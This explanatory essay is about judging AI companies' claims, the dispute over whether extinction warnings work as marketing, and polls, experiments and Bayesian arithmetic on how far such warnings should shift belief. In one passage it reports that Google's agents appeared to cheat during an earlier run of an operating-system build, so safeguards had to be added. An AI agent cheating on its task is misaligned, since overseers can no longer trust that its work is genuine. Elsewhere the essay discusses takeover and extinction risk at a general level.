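# Are Claims about Large Language Models Capability or Marketing? How to Weigh What AI Developers Say

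## Four kinds of claim and four ways to read them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue or answer text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on LLMs. The model handles text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every piece that might come next; the software picks one, adds it and runs the model again. During training, the developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts real text well. They then train it further to make its replies more useful, using people's ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results.

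An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model still only produces text (or something like it). Developers surround it with code that stores a memory of the work, passes the model's instructions to the tools and feeds the results back to the model. *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, calls this code a scaffold. When a company announces that its agent did something remarkable, the credit may belong to the model, the scaffold or whoever wrote the agent's instructions, and outsiders often can't tell which.

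The people who know most about these systems mostly work for the companies that sell them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the internal numbers of their leading models private and publish little about the training text. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the alarm about AI in September 2026, staff at the big developers use new models weeks before the public gets them, and see early data on future models months ahead. In SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026), Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, said that academic research has fallen behind because governments have neglected to fund it, and that the companies' secrecy makes it hard even to know what is happening.

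So anyone who wants to know about a new model has to rely heavily on an interested party, meaning a speaker who gains if the listener believes the claim. A developer's staff know more than outsiders about how their model behaves because they have watched it work. They have no such advantage in predicting how quickly employers will adopt it or how a conflict between people and machines would go.

### What a claim can be about

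Some claims describe capability, meaning what a system can do at its best, under favourable conditions. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92 in usage fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues reviewed Google's write-up and found that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so the Google team added safeguards and ran the task again. Google did not report checking whether the agents had copied from the many small operating systems already on the internet, and it did not release the prompt, code or logs. Kapoor and Narayanan still count the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. One success is enough to make a capability claim true, so a true claim can still omit most of what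 a buyer would want to know.

Buyers usually want to know about reliability, meaning how dependably a system does a task across repeated tries, rewordings and ordinary conditions. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), for example, the philosophers Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni cite a headline in which the chief executive of Anthropic claims that AI models "hallucinate less than humans". (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) This is a claim about a rate, so a single impressive or silly answer isn't enough to support or refute it. Someone would have to choose which people and questions to include in the comparison, then count the false statements from each side.

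The gap between capability and reliability grows with the length of the task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the job, it will finish a twenty-step job with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step the figure is about 82%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation underestimates their success, but it shows how a small error rate per step can become a large one over the whole task. Whether a 36% success rate is useful depends on how easily the user can check the results. A patient with a medical question has no test to run, but a programmer with good automatic tests can run the agent five times and, if the runs are independent, has roughly an 89% chance of getting at least one version that passes.

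Even two opposed schools of AI forecasting accept this distinction. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025) lists points on which they agree, including that high benchmark scores (results on fixed sets of test tasks) do not amount to automating real work. It attributes the gap to "long-tail errors", mistakes on the many unusual cases that each come up rarely. Narayanan's slide talk *AI as Normal Technology* makes the related point that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

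A third kind of claim is about danger. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that staff there earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Other claims are about today's tools. At the Spanish briefing Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, said that these are already dangerous because they can behave harmfully without anyone foreseeing it.

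Some claims are forecasts, such as the 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of large and sudden losses of white-collar jobs. Hubinger's estimate is a forecast too, which matters because a forecast about the distant future can go unchecked for years. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls the extreme case "deep hype". These are promises of a transformed civilisation, so distant and vague that nobody can verify them now, while investment continues. A forecast with a date and a definite outcome is less open to this charge. Statisticians can measure the job losses Amodei warned of. Hubinger's estimate has a date, but a decade without catastrophe would not refute a 10 percent chance of one.

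Some words can be used to make more than one of these kinds of claim. LaCroix and colleagues point out that "agent", "hallucination" and even "language model" each have a narrow technical sense and a grander everyday one. A researcher may say "agent" and mean a model in a loop with some tools, while an investor may take it to mean something with aims of its own. If a critic objects, the speaker can fall back on the narrow sense. They call this "glosslighting" and add that it doesn't require intent to deceive, since a speaker may sincerely mean the narrow sense and still benefit from the other.

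### Sincerity and truth

A speaker may or may not believe a claim, and either way the claim may be true or false. This gives four possible readings, which Hubinger's warning can illustrate.

- Sincere and right. Hubinger believes what he wrote, and the danger really is about that large.
- Sincere and mistaken. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds a view close to this one about the laboratories in general. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that at least some of the companies really believe their warnings, but sees little reason to think that their staff have expertise beyond the technical. He has never seen any of them explain with care how a superintelligent machine with hostile motives would get from there to killing everyone. Technology companies have been accused of this sort of self-persuasion before: Techdirt's *A Guide For Tech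 Journalists* (2022) quotes the journalist Kara Swisher, speaking in 2016, to the effect that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs completely believe their own hype.
- Insincere and wrong. The speaker doesn't believe the warning, which is false, and makes it for the money or the attention.
- Insincere but right. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allow that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing calls to slow AI down, and still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A burglar-alarm salesman who invents a story about local break-ins may be working, without knowing it, in a street that burglars have picked out.

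Many arguments about AI companies confuse whether a claim is true with why someone made it. Proof that an executive exaggerated a danger for gain would not change the size of the danger, though his word would no longer be a reason to believe in it. If he was sincere, that would show only that he believed what he said.

The scheme simplifies real speech in two ways. First, a company's statements can come from people with different beliefs and motives. A safety researcher may draft a warning in earnest, and colleagues in public relations then decide how prominent to make it, so sincerity can vary within a document. Second, belief comes in degrees. Someone who privately thinks a risk is 2 percent but says 10 percent is neither lying outright nor telling the truth.

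### Warnings as sales talk

Many critics think that the companies' warnings work as advertising. The idea has a history outside AI. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that advertises a product by accepting exaggerated claims about its powers. He thought critics and academics were doing this when they believed companies' boasts and then worried about them. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* recounts that the writer Cory Doctorow took up the word the same year. Doctorow's favourite target is the "mind-control ray" that he accuses Mark Zuckerberg of selling to investors, his name for the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. A critic who denounces Meta for controlling minds supports that claim. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to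 Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's post, applies the term to predictions that AI will destroy humanity.

"Hype" needs a definition, since people use it for any enthusiasm they don't share. Scholars have studied technological promises for over twenty years under the name "sociology of expectations", and a contributor to the website of 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, defines hype as a mixture of promotion, exaggerated claims and collective excitement that influences markets, politics and the press. Vinsel's charge of criti-hype also requires exaggeration. It applies to a warning only if the warning overstates what the systems can do, so nobody can support the charge without first establishing what they can do.

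Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks the companies have never delivered that part. In remarks to the BBC quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She also says that while people worry about a machine that might destroy humanity, they overlook the environmental damage and exploited labour that the industry is already responsible for. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects that journalists assume the makers of a technology must know best where it leads, and so let the industry set the terms of the debate. He suspects that the industry's leaders now believe their own myth.

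Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, gives a timeline for the distraction argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). He starts with tobacco executives, who met in 1953 and decided to ask for more research whenever anyone linked smoking to disease. He argues that AI executives do something new by talking up a future danger. A 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission one discuss risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Musk and others called for a pause on new models, but none of the executives among them then paused. By September the Commission's president was repeating the language of extinction and praising voluntary rules, and within months, by his account, she was pressing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The sequence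 fits a deliberate strategy, but it would also fit executives who were worried and politicians who found extinction an easier subject than biased statistics. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was any secret plan.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report to say that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls the AI version "doom trolling" and argues that it is indefensible whether or not the companies believe their own warnings. If they believe their products may bring widespread harm, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

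A reader who commented on Newport's post pointed out that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business endangered humanity and carried on. People do keep doing profitable things they believe are harmful, so carrying on is weak evidence that a company doesn't believe in the danger. The developers would add that if a careful company stopped, it would leave the field to careless ones, an excuse that Newport's Ford example is meant to ridicule. In any case, his dilemma is about blame, and neither half of it bears on how dangerous the technology is.

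The Canadian critic Paris Marx focuses on who gains from stories of rogue agents. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) compares the feared takeover to the plot of a science-fiction film and advises against trusting the industry's account of where its technology is heading. Marx argues that such stories bring press coverage and impress investors, while the larger threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. The outlet Zeteo paired the essay with one by the researcher Nate Soares, who argued that the danger of a takeover is real.

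### Warnings as plain speaking

The opposing camp includes many people who work or have worked at the laboratories. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that this is "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger said Coxon was correct. According to Constantin, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. That is evidence against the idea that the concern comes from a few excitable juniors, but it fits equally well with the suspicion that the people with the most shares voice the most concern.

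Their best argument is based on what insiders say in private. In a post that Marcus reproduces, Coxon writes that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but tone down their language for the press to sound sensible. If Coxon is right, the public warnings are understatements, which would be unusual for advertising. This camp can also point to people who give such warnings but have less to sell. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and has called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

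Another, simpler explanation for the public's disbelief is that people have different experiences with AI. Axios contrasts a manager who uses AI to search and polish emails, and can't see what the fuss is about, with an Anthropic data scientist who spends all day with rapidly improving models and is sometimes spooked by them. Both may be honestly reporting what they have seen.

### Warnings that are both

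Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, rejects the choice between the two camps. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he answers Coxon that a risk can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar stock market flotation. He argues that companies asking investors for such sums need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. He writes: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. "Marketing" in this sense describes a claim's effect, not the motive that "stunt" implies, so a true and sincere claim can also be marketing.

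Newport's truck example shows that this argument is incomplete. No carmaker sells trucks by announcing that they catch fire, and Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry always played down its risks. A warning can help sell a product only if the danger comes from the quality the customer is paying for. An engine fire is a defect, but a machine clever enough to outwit humanity sounds like it has too much of the cleverness being sold, so the warning may impress people as well as frighten them. A company that volunteers that its chatbot gives wrong medical advice isn't advertising, because that danger doesn't come from what customers are paying for.

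So far, most of the evidence about the size of the effect is assertion. Marcus says that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time someone screams that AI will kill us all. Axios, however, describes laboratories in a panic because the public dislikes AI and politicians of both parties may rush to slow it down. Both could be true, since a warning can attract investors and also alarm voters.

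### A useful but ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reject a view that enthusiasts and doomsayers share, that AI is something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though both transformed the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that readers who came round to the thesis because a new model had disappointed them may have misunderstood it.

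Impressive new models therefore don't refute the thesis, at least on jobs. Before a new capability can affect the economy, companies have to build products, rearrange how people work and get past regulators, all of which takes time. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still using this argument to conclude that rapid, widespread job losses of the kind Amodei describes are unlikely. They treat misuse differently, because criminals don't have to wait for companies to reorganise. They accept that the risks of misuse are real, but want governments to strengthen society's defences rather than restrict what companies may release. They also warn against dismissing the companies' demonstrations as hype, and ask for independent evaluators to run such tests properly.

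The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of the labour market and doubts the rest. He argues that AI's dangers can emerge without even its developers knowing, which makes it unlike earlier general-purpose technologies. The education writer Audrey Watters criticises the word "normal" from the other side. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk she gave in November, Watters (2026) treats calling AI normal as itself a rhetorical move. Amber Sinha is closer to the two authors. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) finds the same flawed metaphors behind the panic over rogue minds and the utopian promises. The UN's scientific panel on AI has also cautioned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026).

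Sceptics also have a stake in what they say, though usually a smaller one. Narayanan and Kapoor followed their bestseller, *AI Snake Oil*, with an essay that they called the most influential thing either had done, and they are turning the essay into a book for 2027. Marx hosts a podcast called *Tech Won't Save Us* and wrote the Zeteo essay for paying subscribers. Critics who decided that the companies had been right would have to tell an audience that came to hear the opposite. Commercial rivalry can also be a factor. Luccioni works at Hugging Face, which hosts models anyone can download, the main alternative to the private models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

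## What surveys say about belief in the warnings

Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, asking whether AI leaders mean their warnings. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei had just published an essay asking the leading American developers to slow down together. About half of respondents thought the leaders believed what they were saying, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore's Futurism article *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 26% took the warnings of extinction for a marketing stunt, and calls these sceptics a "loud minority". The poll's margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

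Roughly a quarter of respondents chose neither answer. The Express Tribune describes the options as leaders genuinely believing their warnings, or the warnings being intended as marketing to make AI products appear more powerful or important. Respondents who agree with Serazio that a sincere warning can also sell had to pick one or neither. So the 26% figure for the marketing answer probably understates how many people see some salesmanship in the warnings and overstates how many think the leaders are lying.

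Respondents also judged the danger separately from the leaders' motives. 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity (17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate). Since only about half thought the leaders sincere, at least about one respondent in eight saw such a risk without saying the leaders were sincere. Some of them must hold the "insincere but right" reading, and others may have no view about motives.

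The answers are hard to turn into probabilities. One person's "moderate risk" may be 1% and another's 30%, and someone who is almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity may not expect it to. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, wrote in the site's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) that nobody should assume majority opinion on this subject is a good guide to reality. He took the poll as a sign of how much Americans dislike AI, which seems a safer interpretation.

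### Belief without trust

People can believe that an executive is honestly frightened and still not trust him. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. Someone can accept that Amodei fears what he is building and trust him less because he keeps building it, which is roughly Newport's complaint.

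In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. That wording hedges twice, which makes the concern easy to admit to. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents doing harm, the danger Coxon and Hubinger warn about.

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a similarly low 27% of Americans trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. But "businesses" includes banks with chatbots and shops that screen job applicants with software, so the question has little to do with whether OpenAI or Anthropic describes its own models honestly.

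*Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026) reports a poll taken before the September alarm. YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and asked about several reasons why AI companies might be encouraging people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and make everyday tasks easier. Any two majorities of the same sample overlap, so some people must have credited the companies with both selfish and generous motives. Politico's poll could not record such mixed views because it offered a choice between belief and marketing.

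People have sources other than the companies' warnings for the fear of AI that polls measure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on 24–28 September, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, said his main worry was his job, then brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

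The trend over the year also suggests that September's warnings changed broad attitudes very little. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, and AP-NORC found that 64% said "too fast" in late September. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed. None of these questions mentions extinction, so the warnings may have changed what people think about that risk without changing their general attitudes toward AI.

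Nearly all of these results describe American opinion, which differs from opinion elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 survey of thirty countries by the polling firm Ipsos, in which 59% of respondents said that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Americans were the least likely of any nationality surveyed to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly (31%, against a global average of 54%).

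### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters who asked nearly the same question in 2026 got noticeably different results. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters said that AI was moving too fast. In a YouGov (2026) poll of all adults on 9–11 May, 71% said so. About three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of Independents gave that answer to a similar YouGov question, so the national figure must have been several points below 71%. Writers can therefore make the public look more or less alarmed by choosing which poll to cite.

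The answers a poll permits matter a good deal. Pew Research Center and AP-NORC found nearly the same share of people saying that AI was advancing too fast, but their other results differed. Pew reported a "not sure" answer, which 16% gave, while 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. AP-NORC reported only three answers, with 27% saying "about right" and 8% "too slow". The polls were seven months apart, so the permitted answers may not explain all of the difference.

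The same thing happens with harm. In the Quinnipiac poll 53% thought AI would do more harm than good and 34% the reverse. Gallup let people say that the harm and the good were equal, and 52% said so, which left 39% for more harm and 9% for more good. (Gallup also asked about society in general, and Quinnipiac about day-to-day life.)

Support for halting AI development depends even more on how the question is asked. When Politico asked whether AI is "good enough" and developers should pause, or whether development should continue for its benefits, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is closer to Quinnipiac's result. Most people worried that AI models would act on their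 own to harm humans, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

### Who counts as an expert

The best-known comparison of expert and public opinion on AI is in the Stanford report, where 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next twenty years. The experts were also much more hopeful about its effect on the economy (69% against 21%) and medical care (84% against 44%). Both groups were pessimistic about its effect on elections and personal relationships.

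The numbers come from Pew, which surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024, so they predate a lot of AI progress. They also concern how people work rather than the number of jobs, on which the two groups were closer. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. Only 19% of the experts expected more.

Experts also expect faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a sample of the public for forecasts about AI, and where the two diverged the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours by 2030, and the public said 10%. (Stanford HAI's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80%, which looks like a misprint, since the body of the report says 18% and puts the gap at about 8 points.)

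These gaps may exist because experts know more, or because they have more to gain. Pew counted as an expert anyone based in the US whose work related to AI and who had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024, which could include the developers' own staff. A survey of AI researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025) gives slight evidence that employment matters. Of those working in the industry, 25% thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. The difference is small, but it is in the direction that self-interest predicts. Academics sided with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get the creator's explicit permission first.

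Another much-quoted survey accompanied a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report, and the association invited opinions from the wider field. In the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 79% of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development. The Decoder reports that 475 people took the survey, 67% from academia and 53% from North America.

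Only 36% of those people, or about 170, answered the questions on this theme, so the 79% comes to around 135 researchers who had chosen to comment on the subject. Researchers could also disagree with the statement for opposite reasons, either because they thought the public believed the hype or because they thought it underestimated the systems. The survey is good evidence that many researchers thought the public picture was wrong in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that they thought it was inflated.

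Some researchers outside the companies share the fear of extinction, which counts against the idea that the companies made it up. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists whose experiments are discussed below, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. The wording of such questions has been controversial, though. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam says he regrets taking part in one of these surveys because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think the risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

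Van Erven's objection matters because answers to vague questions depend on what each respondent imagines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the influence of a number the respondent has already seen) among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace's defence is also reasonable, because without the survey the only expert opinions on record would be those of people who volunteer them.

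*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study of 272 international experts, who each picked from a list of 24 risks the three they most feared would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Extinction did not dominate their choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5% on average, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth when specialists rated severity.

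Experts' free-text answers show how deeply they disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible, and another that the current approach does not lead to general AI at all. Both a company that issues warnings and its critics can therefore find experts who support them. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues think a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they surveyed more than 4,000 researchers to find out whether that debate reflects what the field believes.

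### What warnings do to the people who hear them

Polls can't separate the effect of a warning from everything else a person has heard about AI, but an experiment can, by choosing at random who reads the warning. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments to test the argument, made by Bender and others, that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms. The experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

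Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with their opening lines, and the remaining participants saw none. The headlines were about AI as a catastrophic threat for one group, its immediate harms for another and its benefits for the third. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed in content but not in tone. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

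The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with the distraction argument, but the result narrowly missed significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third study. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would appear to be supported by chance if all of them were false. Whichever headlines they read, people still rated AI as more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

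This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which each reader has a fixed amount of worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI as if it were human, points out that this evidence leaves open the effects on institutions. Extinction talk could still influence which projects get funding or which harms regulators look at, even if headlines don't change any reader's mind about bias. Kayser-Bril's timeline is about politicians and officials, so an experiment on the public can't refute it.

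The experiments also come close to testing criti-hype, since people who read the warnings came away thinking AI more capable of causing catastrophe. But the question covered only catastrophe, and it mixed likelihood with capability by asking how likely it was that AI would cause "or be capable of causing" one. The second study also asked how powerful people thought AI was, which is closer to Vinsel's point, but the article's main text reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

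A buyer cares whether AI can do useful work. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest test of that. Between January and May 2026, the researchers asked Americans questions about AI before and after they read several pages of articles. One group, of 97 people after exclusions, read the researchers' "Doomsday" packet, which had extracts from three articles about catastrophic risk. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

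Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which give how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. After reading the Doomsday packet, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000). They also had less faith in safety testing (about 37), but the questions on testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of that shift. The evidence favoured no change, by about seven to one, in whether people thought AI would match or replace human workers, including doctors and teachers.

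That is one small group with no comparison group of its own, and several of the individual questions about doctors and teachers gave inconclusive results. Still, the finding fits Gallup's poll. Most Americans expect AI to cost jobs, yet they still thought AI performs worse than people on every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, from driving to medical advice. Many people seem able to believe that AI may be dangerous without believing that it is competent.

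The rest of Hou and colleagues' study, with 718 people, bears on what LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting. Some participants read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read the same passage with "the mechanisms behind them" instead. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. The researchers caution that a single session can't show what years of exposure to such language might do.

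Hearing arguments about AI risk can also change people's estimates of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk, if developers go ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Estimates shifted most among people who knew least about the subject. However, an audience that starts at 50% isn't typical, and the study had no comparison group. Persuasion may also not lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that nearby harms such as lost jobs and damaged relationships raise public concern, whereas campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation.

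Extinction warnings therefore seem a poor way to advertise to ordinary customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively, and suggests that the warnings scare consumers but work well on investors and big business customers. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) had already claimed that the warnings attract investment, and added that they give a company's executives influence over regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that ChatGPT's release is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry.

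No published experiment appears to have measured whether a warning makes investors value a company more or business customers more willing to pay for its product. Researchers could easily test this by giving professional investors the same company profile with and without the founder's fears about extinction, and asking what they would pay for a stake. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that warnings are good for business rests on the argument that they should be, and on the fact that the money and the warnings have grown together.

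## How far an interested party's word should move a listener

Suppose a developer announces that its new AI model is dangerous, and a listener has no way to examine the model. How much the announcement should change the listener's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A smoke alarm that always sounds in a fire and hardly ever otherwise has a high ratio. If it also sounds whenever somebody makes toast, it has a low ratio, even though it never misses a fire.

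Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were. How far a warning should move the listener then depends on how often the company would warn about a harmless model. If it would do so 30% of the time, then out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 are dangerous and 180 of those draw a warning, while 800 are harmless and 240 of those draw one too. So 180 of the 420 warnings are correct, and a warning should raise the listener's belief from 20% to 43%. If the company likes sounding formidable and would warn about 80% of its harmless models, only 180 of 820 warnings are correct, and the listener's belief should rise only to 22%.

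Multiplying odds is quicker. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The restrained company's warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the odds to 0.75, or a 43% chance. The eager company's warning has a ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises them only to 0.28, or a 22% chance.

Now suppose that outsiders give the eager company's model a test that a dangerous model is eight times likelier to pass than a harmless one. Breaking into a well-defended computer network might be such a test, and outsiders have tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. If the company's model passes, the odds become 0.28 × 8, or about 2.25, and the listener's belief rises to 69%. The test alone would have raised it to 67%, so the company's warning added about two points. It would take eighteen warnings this weak, from people who had each reached their own judgement,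 to raise belief as much as the single test.

It matters that the outsiders chose the test. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of passing any given test and a dangerous one has an 80% chance, a dangerous model is eight times as likely to pass a test chosen in advance. If the company instead privately runs thirty tests and announces one that the model passed, even a harmless model has about a 96% chance of passing at least one, assuming the results are independent. A dangerous model is then only about 1.04 times as likely as a harmless one to produce such an announcement.

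These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often a real AI company would warn about a harmless model. But people who argue about whether the warnings are marketing are mostly disagreeing about that rate.

### Why a motive is not a refutation

The table shows how much a warning from each company should move a listener who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Each company would warn about a dangerous model 90% of the time, but they differ in how often they would warn about one that isn't dangerous.

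| How often the company warns about harmless models | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 43% | 3% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 22% | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 19% | 33% |

The stronger a company's motive to warn, the less its warnings should move a listener. If the company would warn 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, a warning should leave the listener's belief in the danger at its starting 20%. Proof that Amodei gains from his warnings is therefore no evidence that AI is safe.

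A company's warning is evidence against danger only if the company is more likely to warn about a harmless model than a dangerous one, as in the bottom row. This could happen if companies with dangerous models kept quiet for fear of regulators, while those with harmless models exaggerated the danger to impress investors. But a critic who claims that companies behave this way needs more evidence than the fact that they make money.

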